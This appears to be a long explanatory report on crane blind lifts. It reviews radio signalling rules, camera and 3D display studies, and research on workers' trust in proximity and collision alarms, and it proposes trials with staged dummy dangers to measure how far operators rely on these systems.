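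Before the concrete panel leaves the lorry, the operator, the signal person and any lift director must agree on the words they will use, and somebody must test the radios on site. The operator must be able to hear the radio hands-free, because both hands are on the controls. Each instruction has three parts: the movement and its direction, the distance or speed, and a stop command for that movement. OSHA (2008) gave the example "hoist up; 10 feet; hoist stop" when it proposed the rule. OSHA fixed the order but let each site choose the words, because the committee that negotiated the rule found that the trade's phrases varied too much. As the panel comes down behind the stair core, the signal person typically calls out the remaining distance.

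*Computer Vision Systems for Tower Cranes* (Shahin, Valdman and Shohet, 2026) lists the usual mistakes: the operator and signal person may mean opposite things by "right", speak different languages, overcorrect or react late. To prevent confusion over direction, OSHA requires the signal person to give every direction from the operator's point of view, so a signal person facing the crane has to reverse left and right. Overcorrection happens partly because the load swings like a pendulum. On 40 metres of rope, a full swing back and forth takes almost 13 seconds, so a signal person who calls "left" when the load is at the far right of its swing is correcting an error that would have disappeared about 3 seconds later, when the load swung back to the centre.

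*Measuring Operator's Situation Awareness in Smart Operation of Cranes* (Fang and Cho, 2017) cites an analysis of 212 crane accidents and near misses in which errors by operators and signal persons accounted for 24 percent. The figure does not show how many of those errors involved a radio.

### What a camera changes at each abort point

A trolley camera sends its picture to the cab wirelessly and usually has several zoom levels. It lets the operator see reasons to stop that, with radio alone, someone on the ground would have to report.

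| Point in the lift | What the operator knows by radio | What the picture can add |
|---|---|---|
| Before the load leaves the ground | The rigger's word that the rigging is sound | A missing sling, a loose bundle or a hook that is off centre |
| Load a few inches up | The load reading, and the rigger's report of any tilt | A load that slides or turns |
| Travel towards the stair core | The view from the cab, until the load disappears | The load and the ground beside its path after that point |
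| Blind descent | The signal person's instructions | People walking towards the landing place |
| Last metre | The signal person's instructions and the load reading | Workers and props beside the load, but hardly any sign of its height above the floor |

The clearest gain is probably that operators can see the rigging and refuse a badly tied load while it is still on the ground. Shahin and colleagues argue, without having measured it, that the picture also makes operators feel more responsible, because they can no longer say they didn't see how the load was tied. That argument could be unfair to an operator who looked and saw nothing wrong.

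If the 3.2-tonne panel hangs from two slings at 60 degrees to the horizontal, each sling carries about 1.8 tonnes. With shorter slings at 30 degrees, attached to the same lifting points, each carries 3.2 tonnes. From above, the two arrangements look almost identical because only the height of the hook differs. Fraying may also be too small to show, so the rigger still has to check the slings by hand.

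### What the picture leaves out

A view from above shows depth badly. If a camera on the trolley is 45 metres above the floor and a flat load is lowered from 3 metres to 2 metres above the floor, the load shrinks by about 2 percent on the screen, which hardly anyone would notice. A camera on the hook, 5 metres above the load, shows the descent more clearly. The load stays the same size on the screen, but the floor around it grows by 14 percent over the same metre.

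The load hides more of the floor from the hook camera than from the trolley camera. A load 4 metres wide and 3 metres above the floor hides a strip 6.4 metres wide from the hook camera and 4.3 metres wide from the trolley camera. The hook camera would not show a worker's foot a metre outside the load's edge, although it might show the rest of the worker.

The operator also has to choose between a wide picture and a detailed one. With a 60-degree lens, the trolley camera covers 52 metres of floor, and a person about half a metre across takes up about 18 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. At a 10-degree zoom, the same person takes up about 120 pixels, but the picture covers less than 8 metres. A person walking in from the edge of that picture at 1.4 metres per second reaches the side of a 4-metre load in 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds from the edge of the wide picture.

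Changing the zoom by hand takes attention away from the load, so *Top View Deep Learning Object Detection using Active Perception in Construction Environment* (Sutjaritvorakul, 2024) presents a camera that adjusts its own zoom. The zoom also helps a worker-detection model recognise people who would otherwise appear too small, though such a model brings back the problem of false alarms.

Fang and Cho warn that a vivid picture may distract operators and add to their mental workload when they struggle with its depth and narrow view. The picture also helps only while somebody is watching it. Suppose the panel is descending at 0.5 metres per second when a worker steps underneath. If the signal person's call takes 3 seconds to produce a response, the panel drops 1.5 metres before the brakes act. An operator watching the screen might respond in 1.8 seconds, including 0.3 seconds of video delay,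 and the panel would drop 0.9 metres. But if the operator glances at the screen only every 5 seconds, the wait for the next glance adds 2.5 seconds on average, and the panel drops about 2.2 metres, which is further than it drops with the signal person's call.

A wireless picture can also fail. The operator will notice a black screen, but a frozen picture can still show an empty landing area after people have walked into it. A clock that the camera itself adds to the picture would reveal the fault. The US duty to stop when signal contact is lost does not clearly apply if only the video fails and the signals go by radio. A site should still require a stop until the operator and signal person agree to continue by radio alone, since the operator may have been relying on the picture and the signal person may have been saying less because of it.

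### When the picture and the signal person disagree

Suppose the signal person signals to lower the panel, but the operator sees someone under it on the screen. OSHA used a nearly identical case in 2008 to explain its rule on stopping to communicate. In its example, the operator sees that a worker has moved under the load, out of the signal person's view, and must stop safely and tell the signal person. The example did not involve a camera, but the same reasoning applies because the operator has information that the signal person lacks.

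The operator must obey the signal person's call to stop even if the screen shows a clear landing place. The load may be hiding a worker on the floor below.

The harder case is a disagreement about direction, with no obvious danger. The picture suggests that the panel should go left, and the signal person asks for right. An operator who follows the picture is in effect taking instructions from a second source, although only one person at a time may direct the crane. The signal person may have seen a prop that the load hides from the camera. A hook camera can also turn with the hook, so that left on the screen is no longer left at the controls. The operator should therefore hold the load and ask. *Neither the picture nor the signal person can overrule the other on a movement, but either is enough for a stop.*

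### Whether a camera can replace the signal person

The section containing the US rule does not explain what a full view is, so a contractor could argue that an operator with a camera has one and that the rule no longer applies. The section mentions video only as a way of sending signals to the operator, alongside radio and direct line of sight, and that use assumes somebody is giving signals. A camera above the load also cannot show the floor beneath it, so it is hard to call the view full.

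California's rule for cranes in general industry is looser. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Signals* requires a signal person when the operator lacks a "full and direct view", unless the employer provides "a signaling or control device" for directing the operator safely. The word "direct" suggests that a picture on a screen does not meet the view requirement, but a camera might qualify as a device under the exception. The rule also has supplemental requirements for mobile cranes in construction, which a building contractor should check before relying on the exception.

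Without a signal person, nobody has to put what they see into words, two people cannot misunderstand each other, and one fewer person stands near the load. But a signal person sees the load from the side, which an overhead camera cannot, and can hold back a worker who is about to walk underneath. The signal person also checks the operator, and nobody does that when the operator works alone with a screen. Shahin and colleagues, who favour making cameras compulsory, describe the picture as complementing radio guidance rather than replacing it.

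In principle, a remote landing place might not need a signal person if barriers kept everyone out and another camera showed the load from the side. The federal rule does not allow for this, and no trial seems to have compared blind lifts guided by camera alone with those guided by both a camera and a signal person.

### What the camera studies measured

In *CRANIUM* (1993), Everett and Slocum describe a full-scale system they built with a camera on the boom and a monitor in the cab. In field tests, it raised productivity by 16 to 21 percent on lifts that needed moderate or high precision. They also concluded that it made cranes safer, but their abstract gives no figure. In 2006, Lee and colleagues described a prototype that combined wireless video with radio tags. According to Shahin and colleagues, it shortened lifting cycles by 9.9 to 38.9 percent, averaging 26.5 percent.

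Shapira, Rosenfeld and Mizrahi (2008), in *Vision System for Tower Cranes*, developed a live video system with industry and timed many lifts with it. The time savings depended on the type of lift, the light and whatever blocked the view. Shahin and colleagues put the savings at 14 to 29 percent of travel time and 11 to 26 percent of the whole cycle. The other benefits listed came from field feedback. In both projects, the people who developed the system also assessed it, which calls for some caution, although the time savings are similar across all three systems.

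Shahin and colleagues compared safety as well as cycle times at a seven-floor residential building in Haifa, Israel, where two tower cranes were at work. They took 20 observations with a trolley camera and 20 without. The average cycle, from picking up the load to placing it, took 5.25 minutes with the camera and 7.00 without, a reduction of 25 percent. Calculated from their figures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 1.4 to 2.1 minutes, so ordinary variation between lifts does not explain it.

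It is less clear that the camera produced the result. The paper variously describes the control as other cranes on the same site, a separate control site, and a stage of the work without the camera. The site had only two cranes, so the study may only compare one crane and its crew with another, and a faster hoist or a shorter route could produce the same result. The paper calls the statistical test paired but does not explain how the lifts were matched or report how many were blind.

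Shahin and colleagues point out that the operator with the camera had less experience than the operator without it (5 years versus 7). But the signal person for the crane with the camera had more experience than the other crane's (3 years versus 2).

The crane with the camera had one near miss, and the crane without it had three. If the camera made no difference and both cranes did the same work, there would still be a 31 percent chance that the camera crane had at most one of the four near misses. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that they counted incidents rather than incidents per lift. They say the counts cover a 24-month project, but the building was in its 20th month when they studied it. The site safety officer rated the camera's effect on safety 5 out of 5, which is one person's opinion.

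The paper estimates that buying the system brings an economic benefit of about 257,000 shekels a year. Of this, 150,000 comes from assuming that the camera prevents two minor accidents a year at 75,000 each. The study's data don't support that assumption, because the crane or cranes without a camera had no such accidents in the whole period. Without it, the benefit falls to about 107,000 shekels. That still exceeds the cost, but it depends on another estimate, that a camera saves 10,000 shekels a month. This estimate comes from experienced users who report saving at least two working days a month, particularly while the building's frame is going up, whereas the Haifa building had already reached its finishing phase.

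### 3D displays and situation awareness

A 3D display can show depth, which an overhead camera does not. Lee and colleagues developed one for blind lifts in 2012, using sensors on the crane and a digital model of the building. Fang and Cho object that such a model gives the operator a general idea of the surroundings but does not show changes such as vehicles, workers and newly erected structures.

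Their own system, for mobile cranes, starts with a laser scan of the site. Software turns the scanned obstacles into simple boxes, and a camera updates their positions when vehicles or materials move. Sensors measure the boom's angle, length and direction and the swing of the load. A tablet shows the scene in 3D, and the system gives the operator visual and audible warnings if it predicts a collision.

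The software calculates the gap between the boom and each obstacle from their measured positions, so errors in those measurements make the calculated gap inaccurate. An error of half a degree in the angle of a 40-metre boom shifts its tip by about 35 centimetres. If the camera misses a lorry that has driven in since the scan, the display can show a clear path where the lorry is standing.

Fang and Cho studied whether the display improved *situation awareness*, which they define, following the researcher Mica Endsley, as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and foreseeing what it will do next. A crane operator might perceive that the panel is 2 metres from a wall, understand that the wind is pushing it that way, and foresee that it will hit the wall unless the crane moves.

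Researchers measure situation awareness in three main ways. They can track a person's eye movements or brain activity, though these don't reliably show what the person understands. They can infer it from how well the person does the task, though good results can have other causes. They can also ask questions. In SAGAT, a well-known method, researchers freeze the task at random moments and ask the person what is going on, which disrupts the work. In SPAM, they leave the situation in place and time the person's answers, because they count knowing where to find information as part of awareness.

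Fang and Cho adapted SPAM for their field test. Five operators with 8 to 16 years of experience had 30 minutes of training and then made 12 lifts each, 60 in all. In the easier task, nothing stood between the pick-up and landing points. In the harder one, the operators lifted the load over a row of trees 15 metres high and could hardly see the load from the cab when it was above the trees. They made some lifts with only the usual load indicator and others with the 3D display as well. During each lift, a questioner asked the operator for one piece of information, such as the current clearance from an obstacle or the expected duration of the lift, and the operator paused the crane to answer.

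With the display, the operators answered 17.5 percent faster in the easier task and 28.6 percent faster in the harder one, where the view was worse. Their answers were also 2.3 and 9.5 percent more correct, respectively. The larger gains in the harder task are consistent with the display making up for what the operator cannot see. But Fang and Cho caution that five operators may be too few for statistical significance, and that the questioner knew when the operator had the display. The answer times also varied more with the display than without it.

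The method also favours the display. Two of the six questions were about clearance and boom reach, which the system calculates, so a faster answer may only mean that the operator read a number off the screen. SPAM would count that as awareness. The answer key came from the system, so an operator who repeated a wrong reading could still have scored well. None of the questions was about whether the lift should stop.

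Fang's *Real-time safety assistance to improve operators' situation awareness in crane lifting operations*, the dissertation behind this work, reports that the system identified possible collisions and gave timely warnings. It also used five indicators to measure how well operators performed the lifts. Fang, Chen and colleagues later tested a similar display on an offshore platform and added a camera that tracks the load's swing (*Vision-based load sway monitoring to improve crane safety in blind lifts*, 2018). They report how accurately the system tracked the crane and its load, but not what operators decided.

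### Whether faster lifts are safer

The time savings are the best-supported finding in these studies, and it is tempting to treat them as a sign of better decisions. Shahin and colleagues do so when they argue that shorter cycles and fewer near misses go together, and that efficiency therefore supports safety. One comparison cannot establish that, but their figures do suggest where the time went. The paper gives an idle time for the ground workers (4.0 minutes with the camera, 5.5 without) and one for the operator (1.25 and 1.5 minutes). In both groups the two add up exactly to the cycle time. The operator's idle time is mostly loading and unloading, so the workers' idle time is probably the part of the cycle when the crane is moving. *If so, 1.5 of the 1.75 minutes saved came while the crane was moving the load or returning for the next one.*

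Those are the minutes an operator spends slowing down, stopping to check, or asking the signal person to repeat an instruction. Some of these pauses are unnecessary, and a camera that removes them makes the lift quicker and safer, because the load spends less time over people and the operator makes fewer corrections that set it swinging. At other times, the operator pauses because they are unsure. If the picture reassures them while a danger remains, for example because the load hides a worker, the time saved comes from skipping checks that were needed.

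Operators may also use a better view to work with smaller margins. In the earlier panel example, watching the screen cut the response time from 3 seconds to 1.8. If the operator then lowers the panel at 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.5, it drops about 1.4 metres before the brakes act, almost the same as the 1.5 metres without the camera. The braking distance is also two and a half times as long, so the lift is faster but the worker underneath is slightly worse off. The studies did not report descent speeds or how close loads came to people and walls, so it is unknown whether operators do this.

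A site can also lose the safety gain by using the time saved to make more lifts. A crane that takes 5.25 minutes per cycle instead of 7.00 can make a third more lifts in a shift, so the risk per lift has to fall by a quarter to keep accidents per shift the same. If the site uses the time to finish earlier instead, any fall in the risk per lift means fewer accidents.

### A trial that would count aborts

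None of these studies appears to have counted how often operators stopped, or failed to stop, when they should have. A trial could measure this by staging dangers with dummies on a closed part of a site, much as a site can test what a detector misses.

If operators stop in time for 70 percent of staged dangers by radio alone, a trial needs about 120 dangers in each condition to detect a rise to 85 percent with a camera, assuming the lifts are independent. Lifts by the same operator resemble each other, so a safer plan would be to have 24 operators face 6 dangers each in both conditions, giving 144 per condition. Only one lift in five should contain a danger, to keep the operators from expecting trouble. Each operator would then make 60 lifts, as many as Fang and Cho's five operators made together. At 7 minutes a lift, that takes 7 hours per operator, and the whole trial would occupy a crane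 for about 21 eight-hour days.

The dangers should cover the points in the lift where the camera is supposed to help, and some where it might harm:

- a load with one sling visibly unhooked
- a dummy that moves under the load where the signal person cannot see it
- a dummy that the load hides from the camera but not from the signal person
- a picture that freezes just before a dummy enters the landing place

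Some of the safe lifts should look alarming, for example with a dummy standing behind a barrier, so that the trial can also count needless stops. Otherwise, an operator who stopped every lift would score perfectly.

Half the operators should start with the camera and half without, and the same signal persons should work in both conditions. A judge who does not know whether the operator had a camera can use separate footage to decide whether each stop was correct or needless, and whether any necessary stops were missed. The footage should also be used to measure the speed of the descent and the smallest distance between the load and any dummy, which would show whether operators leave narrower margins when they have a better view. Operators may be careful with a new screen at first and relax later, so they should repeat the trial after a month of normal work with the camera.

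## Testing whether operators trust the system too much or too little

A trial that counts stops can show that an operator carried on when they should have stopped, but it can't show why. The operator may have been unable to see the danger, or may have quit looking because the alarm was silent. Repositioning the camera could fix a poor view, but it would do little for an operator who relies too much on the alarm.

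### Why a rating is not enough

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask operators to rate it. Suppose an operator rates an AI person-detection system 8 out of 10, and the system detects 98 of 100 staged dummies at noon but only 70 of 100 at dusk. The rating may be too low for noon and too high for dusk, and nobody can tell which condition the operator had in mind. The rating also doesn't measure what the operator does. An operator who rates the system 8 may still ask the signal person for a check before every descent, while one who rates it 5 may never check because there is no time.

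A site has to compare the system's measured performance in particular conditions with the operator's measured behaviour in the same conditions. The operator's trust rating may then help to explain that behaviour.

The right amount of dependence on a system varies with how often it succeeds and what is gained or lost when it succeeds, fails or is interrupted. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) set these gains and losses as points in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. Their participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves, and could either let it carry on or interrupt it and do the job by joystick. They gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, and scored nothing for interrupting. If p is the robot's chance of success, letting it carry on earns 3p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero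 when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent. Interrupting a robot that succeeds nine times in ten therefore shows too little dependence, and leaving alone one that succeeds four times in ten shows too much, whatever rating the participant gives it.

Nobody can assign points this precisely for a crane, but by the same reasoning, an operator can skip looking at the landing area only if the system almost never misses a person there.

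Mangalindan and colleagues also estimated each participant's trust from behaviour alone, and the estimates tracked participants' survey ratings. So ratings and behaviour can agree in a task with points, clear outcomes and quick feedback, but work in a mine or a cab offers less of all three.

### How 208 mineworkers rated their systems

For *Automated Systems and Trust* (2019), Swanson, Bellanca and Helton asked workers in US underground coal mines one question about their trust in the proximity detection systems on machines that haul coal and equipment: "How confident are you that mobile proximity detection will prevent a collision?" Workers answered on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (always).

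Twelve US underground coal mines had such systems on mobile machines in 2017, and workers from seven mines took part. Researchers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health interviewed 223 people for five to ten minutes each. They dropped 14 who gave no usable rating and one who worked at a mine outside the sample, leaving 208. The mean rating was 6.57, with a standard deviation of 2.44, so many workers' ratings were well above or below the mean.

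Ratings differed significantly between mines. The mean was 8.04 at Mine B, compared with 5.66 at Mine D and 6.05 at Mine A. None of the other factors that Swanson and colleagues tested made a significant difference. The table gives the main ones, with the probability (p) of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | Mean rating | p |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on training | 6.60 with, 6.48 without | 0.74 |
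| Little or no training | 6.97, against 6.41 for everyone else | 0.21 |
| Age | 6.53 (19–29), 6.42 (30–49), 6.98 (50–69) | 0.41 |
| Years in mining | From 6.16 (0–5 years) to 7.29 (31 or more) | 0.25 |
| Years with the system | 6.60 (under 1), 6.52 (1–2), 6.57 (more than 3) | 0.98 |
| Make of system | 6.44 and 6.73 | 0.33 |

The evidence against an effect is much firmer for hands-on training than for experience. The 95 percent confidence interval for training, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.6 points lower to 0.9 points higher, which rules out a large effect on the average rating. For the most experienced miners compared with the newest, it runs from about 0.1 points lower to 2.4 points higher, so a sizeable effect of experience could have gone undetected.

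The paper's means and standard deviations put the differences between Mine B and the other two mines at about one standard deviation each, normally a large effect, although the paper calls them small and reports effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.25. A typical worker at Mine B would rate the system higher than roughly five in six workers at Mine D. Across all seven mines, though, most of the variation in ratings was between people at the same mine, and the mine itself accounted for only about 6 percent.

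The mine effect could also be due to chance. Swanson and colleagues ran 13 tests, and if nothing had any effect, at least one test would still produce a result that strong about 8 percent of the time. The mines were also a convenience sample, and some belonged to the same company. According to the paper's table, one of the seven, Mine C, had no system on its haulage machines or scoops, so its 18 workers were presumably rating equipment they no longer used.

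The study's biggest limit is that Swanson and colleagues did not measure how often any system detected a person or what workers did near the machines. They suggest that some workers may overtrust or distrust their system, but a worker who answered 9 may have been right. The ratings also could not show whether anybody would use an override, as a miner did before his death in 2017.

### What a mine effect could mean

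If Mine B's system worked better than Mine D's, its higher rating would be a sign of good calibration. Tunnels differ in ways that affect these systems, and Swanson and colleagues cite research on interference from other electronic equipment, including the dust monitors that miners wear. Mines A and B used the same make of system and the same mining method, and each had equipped only some of its machines. So if a difference in performance explains the two-point gap between them, it probably comes from how each mine set up and maintained the equipment.

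A system's reputation may also affect trust ratings. Swanson and colleagues cite a finding that a single co-worker or supervisor can shape how operators see an automated system. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation, which is likely true of miners, since few can inspect a magnetic field. A respected foreman who praises the system, or describes a day it failed, could change a whole shift's ratings without any change in the equipment.

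Swanson and colleagues also discuss workload. They note that Mine A had the most underground workers and Mine D the fewest, and that a mine's size could affect its work practices. Mine B was third in size, so size could explain the differences in trust only if trust peaked at mid-sized mines, and seven mines are too few to test that.

If the systems perform differently, Mine D needs a technician, but if only their reputations differ, Mine B may need a warning that its system is no better than the others. The mines could find out by staging the same 59 dummy tests described earlier at each site, in the ordinary working areas, and comparing the detection rates with the ratings.

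### Farmers and students with the same alarm

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, measured behaviour as well as trust. Participants steered a simulated farm vehicle for an hour, using the arrow keys to keep a moving square inside a box. A collision alarm turned red when a deer stood in the way. Participants could see the view ahead only by holding down the spacebar, which interrupted their steering. Each press was therefore a sign that the participant was checking for themselves instead of depending on the alarm.

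Sanchez compared 20 young men from Iowa and Illinois who had operated tractors and combine harvesters with 20 students who had no such experience. The task lasted an hour, divided into 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the system was right in 95.4 percent of them. Ten of its 11 errors were false alarms for half the participants and misses for the other half.

The farmers were less likely than the students to depend on an alarm without looking outside, but the two groups did not differ in their trust ratings or their estimates of the system's reliability. Swanson and colleagues cite Sanchez's research as evidence that experienced farmers had lower trust, but his summary of results shows a difference only in behaviour, which a survey of these 40 people would have missed.

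The mismatch between trust ratings and behaviour was even clearer across age groups. Sanchez also tested 60 adults aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75, none with farm experience. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues later described this sample in a journal article, *Understanding reliance on automation* (2014). The older adults gave the system higher trust ratings than the younger adults did, yet they checked the view more often when the alarm sounded.

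A trust rating also depends on how recently the operator has seen errors. Some participants met all the errors in the first half hour, and others met the same number in the second half hour. The second group gave lower ratings at the end. A site that surveys its operators the week after a run of faults may therefore record distrust that would have faded a month later, even if the equipment had not changed.

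Participants who experienced false alarms checked more when the alarm sounded, and those who experienced misses checked more when it was silent. This agrees with Schuler's finding that people adjust separately to each kind of error. The adjustment took time: among the younger adults, the groups' checking diverged within the first half hour when the alarm was silent, but only in the second half hour when it sounded.

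Farming experience may explain less of the farmers' extra checking than it seems to. The farmers worked on laptops in their home region, while the students used larger screens in Atlanta. Each combination of experience and error type had only 10 people. Deer appeared about once a minute, and the rules encouraged checking because steering away on a false alarm counted as a collision. A crane operator who stops needlessly usually loses only seconds, so they have less reason to check first.

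The truck drivers Ruff studied and the crane operators Fang and Cho studied, described earlier, were doing their own jobs on full-size machines. But Ruff counted alarms, and Fang and Cho timed answers to questions, so neither study shows whether those operators relied on the equipment too much.

### What silence tells a driver

In Sanchez's simulation, when the alarm was silent, the path was nearly always clear. On a real machine, the alarm can also be silent because the sensors have lost their view. Car makers try to show drivers the difference in *lane keeping assist*, which steers a car to keep it between the lane markings. A dashboard symbol shows whether the system currently detects the markings, so the driver knows when to take over.

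In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked that symbol against 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. Only the makers can see what the car's own camera software detects, and no record exists of whether the markings were detectable at each second. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the dashboard symbol, the driver's steering force, and the confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen.

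They could not directly observe whether the markings were hard to detect at a given moment, so they treated each of the three signals as an imperfect indicator of it. Each second produces one of eight combinations of the signals, and a *latent-class model* estimates the error rates that would make the observed mix of combinations most likely. The model assumes that the signals err independently, so if the two cameras tend to fail together, the symbol is probably less accurate than the main estimate.

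By that estimate, lane detection was degraded 13 percent of the time, and the symbol indicated this in only 47 percent of those seconds (95 percent confidence interval 34 to 62). The figure was 79 percent for Honda and under half for Toyota and Hyundai. Yang and colleagues also looked at stretches of two seconds or more in which the separate camera had low confidence. In half of them, the car never indicated a problem. When it did, the warning was usually immediate, so a driver gains little by waiting for a late one.

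These figures allow a rough calculation of what silence is worth. Before looking at the dashboard, a driver could put the chance of degraded detection at 13 percent. If the symbol shows that the system has found the lane, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. For the Honda model it falls from about 5 percent to about 1. *Silence from a system that misses half of its own failures changes the odds very little, yet it looks the same to the driver as silence from a good one.*

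Yang and colleagues then examined the 48 seconds per driving hour when the symbol showed nothing wrong, the separate camera had low confidence, and the driver was applying little steering force. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more than after comparable seconds when both systems detected the lane. Part of this difference may be measurement error, since the separate camera also measured the position and its readings get noisier when its confidence is low. But it was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable.

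The data come from a collection of difficult drives, so lane detection probably fails less often in ordinary traffic. They also don't measure trust directly, because nobody asked the drivers about it. Drivers steered hard more often after the symbol indicated a problem, but the difference disappeared when Yang and colleagues accounted for bends in the road. The drivers seem to have been responding to the road and paying little attention to the symbol.

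A person-detector in a crane cab can mislead the operator if it shows a green light whenever its software is running. If concrete dust covers the lens, the system detects no one and reports no fault, so the light stays green. A buyer should ask whether the system can distinguish an empty landing area from one it cannot see, and then test the light by covering the lens.

### A test with planted errors

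A site can measure dependence by staging events and recording what the operator does. The test needs four kinds of event, scored separately.

| Planted event | How to stage it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Put a dummy in the path and leave the system on | Whether the operator stops in time |
| False alarm | Trigger the alarm with nothing there | Whether the operator stops, checks first or carries on |
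| Miss | Put a dummy in the path and mute the alarm | Whether the operator notices without help |
| Aid switched off | Tell the operator that the aid is off, then put a dummy in the path | Whether the operator notices without help |

The alarms measure compliance, the misses measure reliance, and the events with the aid switched off give a baseline. If an operator notices 7 of 10 dummies with the aid off but only 3 of 10 when it is on and silent, the silence has probably made them less watchful. If they notice 3 of 10 both times, they cannot see the landing place well enough, and it would be unfair to lecture them about over-reliance.

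Before testing operators, the site has to measure the system's detection rate at each time of day and in each kind of weather the test will cover. The whole test should take place in a closed area, with dummies, a harmless load and a second person with an independent stop control. If the system normally stops the crane itself, the site has to disable that function for the planted misses. There is little operator compliance to observe with such a system, so the planted misses are the informative part of the test.

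The planted errors can themselves change the operator's behaviour. Sanchez's participants adapted within an hour, so an operator who meets 10 misses in a morning will start checking everything by lunchtime. On a crane that makes 200 movements a day, two planted errors per shift over 25 working days would leave 99 percent of movements undisturbed. Operators should know that a test is under way, but not when the errors will come. They should also know that the results will not count against them, since otherwise they may stop for every alarm until the test is over. People who know about a test still tend to be more careful, so the results will probably make operators look more careful than they usually are.

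Asking operators to rate their trust at the start and end of the test takes almost no effort. If two operators give the same rating but behave differently, site managers will know not to rely on ratings alone next time.

### Two operators compared

Suppose two operators of similar cranes, different from the pair with overlapping jibs in the earlier example, each face 20 true alarms, 20 false alarms and 10 planted misses. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for each operator's long-run rate.

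| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for true alarms | 19 of 20 (75–100 percent) | 18 of 20 (68–99 percent) |
| Stops for false alarms | 15 of 20 (51–91 percent) | 4 of 20 (6–44 percent) |
| Notices planted misses | 3 of 10 (7–65 percent) | 8 of 10 (44–97 percent) |

Operator A stops for nearly every alarm, true or false, and seldom notices a danger without one. This pattern fits someone who relies on the system to watch for danger. Operator B seems to check before acting, and so can tell most false alarms from true ones. Operator B also keeps checking when the alarm is silent.

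Marking A down for the 15 needless stops would be a mistake, because under the earlier authority table, the operator must hold the load whenever the AI system reports a person. B broke that rule up to 16 times. Without such a rule, B's habit is efficient as long as the load still has room to stop after the glance. A trolley at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres in a one-second glance, so the site should record whether and where the load stopped.

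A single combined score would hide most of this. B responded correctly to 42 of the 50 events, counting it as correct to carry on through a false alarm. An operator who stopped for only 14 true alarms, ignored all 20 false ones and noticed 8 misses would also score 42, but would have driven on through six real warnings.

Because the counts are small, some of these differences are much less certain than others. The gap between 19 and 18 means nothing. If A and B were equally likely to stop for false alarms, a gap as wide as 15 against 4 would arise only about 0.1 percent of the time, so that difference is almost certainly real. For the planted misses, a gap at least as wide as 3 against 8 would arise about 7 percent of the time between equally watchful operators. This gap is a good reason to watch operator A more closely or repeat the test, but a poor one for taking A off blind lifts.

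Whether A relies on the system too much also depends on how good the system is. The next table shows how many of 100 dangers each operator would stop for, with or without an alarm, if the scores are taken at face value.

| Dangers the system detects | Operator A stops for | Operator B stops for |
|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 (noon) | 94 | 90 |
| 91 of 100 | 89 | 89 |
| 70 of 100 (dusk) | 76 | 87 |

A's habit of not checking when the system is silent does almost no harm at noon, because the system rarely misses a danger then. At dusk, the same habit lets through 11 more dangers than B's does. An operator can therefore be well calibrated at midday and over-reliant by evening without changing their behaviour. A's small lead at noon comes from the single extra true alarm, so it is not good evidence that A's way of working is better there.

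Judging a whole site takes fewer events per person than judging each operator. Twelve operators with 10 planted misses each give 120 events, which would estimate a site-wide rate of 50 percent to within about 9 points either way if every response were independent. The actual margin would be wider because responses from the same operator tend to be similar.

### Training and displays that might correct trust

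Some indirect evidence supports showing operators the system's failures during training. Sanchez describes experiments by Lee and Moray with a simulated pump, in which a failure cut trust sharply after a long run of good performance but had little effect when it came among other failures. An operator who first sees the system miss a dummy in a training yard may therefore react more sensibly to the first miss on site.

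Sanchez's results suggest that training should start with a faultless system and introduce errors later. Younger participants who first used a faultless system for half an hour began to treat alarms differently, depending on the kind of error they met, about 12 minutes after the errors started. Those who met errors from the start took about 30 minutes. He thinks familiarity with the system may explain the difference, but the groups were small. Too many planted failures could also do harm. Participants who met false alarms in the first half of the hour barely began to rely on alarms again in the second half, although the system made no further errors.

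The lack of any training effect among the mineworkers is weak evidence against training. Swanson and colleagues compared average ratings, but good training ought to lower the ratings of people who trust a system too much and raise those of people who trust it too little, so the average could stay the same while everybody improved. Trained workers' ratings should then be closer together, but they varied more among workers who reported classroom training (standard deviation 2.81) than among the rest (2.19). However, the workers came from mines with different equipment and conditions, so their true levels of protection may have differed too.

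A second remedy is to state the system's known limits. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a Tesla case study to argue that gaps between what users think a system can do and what it can actually do contribute to automation bias. It recommends qualification standards for users' understanding, but the case study does not test them. A general caution seems to achieve little. Sanchez told all his participants that the system was very reliable but not perfect, and most still underestimated its reliability. Even giving Schuler's participants actual figures helped only slightly.

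Specific limits should work better, because the operator can act on them. An operator who reads "Does not detect people without a tag" knows to watch the delivery driver. For the radar on Ruff's truck, a useful warning would have included the blind area by the rear axle. This is a common-sense argument, which a site could check with the planted misses by comparing dummies inside the stated blind area with dummies outside it.

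Displaying the system's confidence is popular in principle, but no design can fully reveal the workers the system misses. A worker who scores below the detector's threshold never appears on the screen, so the operator sees no low score beside them. Scores can help an operator judge a doubtful alarm, but to warn of possible misses the display has to describe the viewing conditions. The lane symbol was meant to do this, and it failed about half the time.

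*Transparent systems, opaque results* tests more directly whether extra information prevents people from following bad advice. On the eight trials when the automated aid recommended the worse manoeuvre, participants with a more transparent display followed it 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and the data are compatible with the more transparent display changing the rate of wrong decisions by anything from a decrease of 8 percentage points to an increase of about 26. People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, 75.3 percent against 56.6, so they noticed some errors without the display's help.

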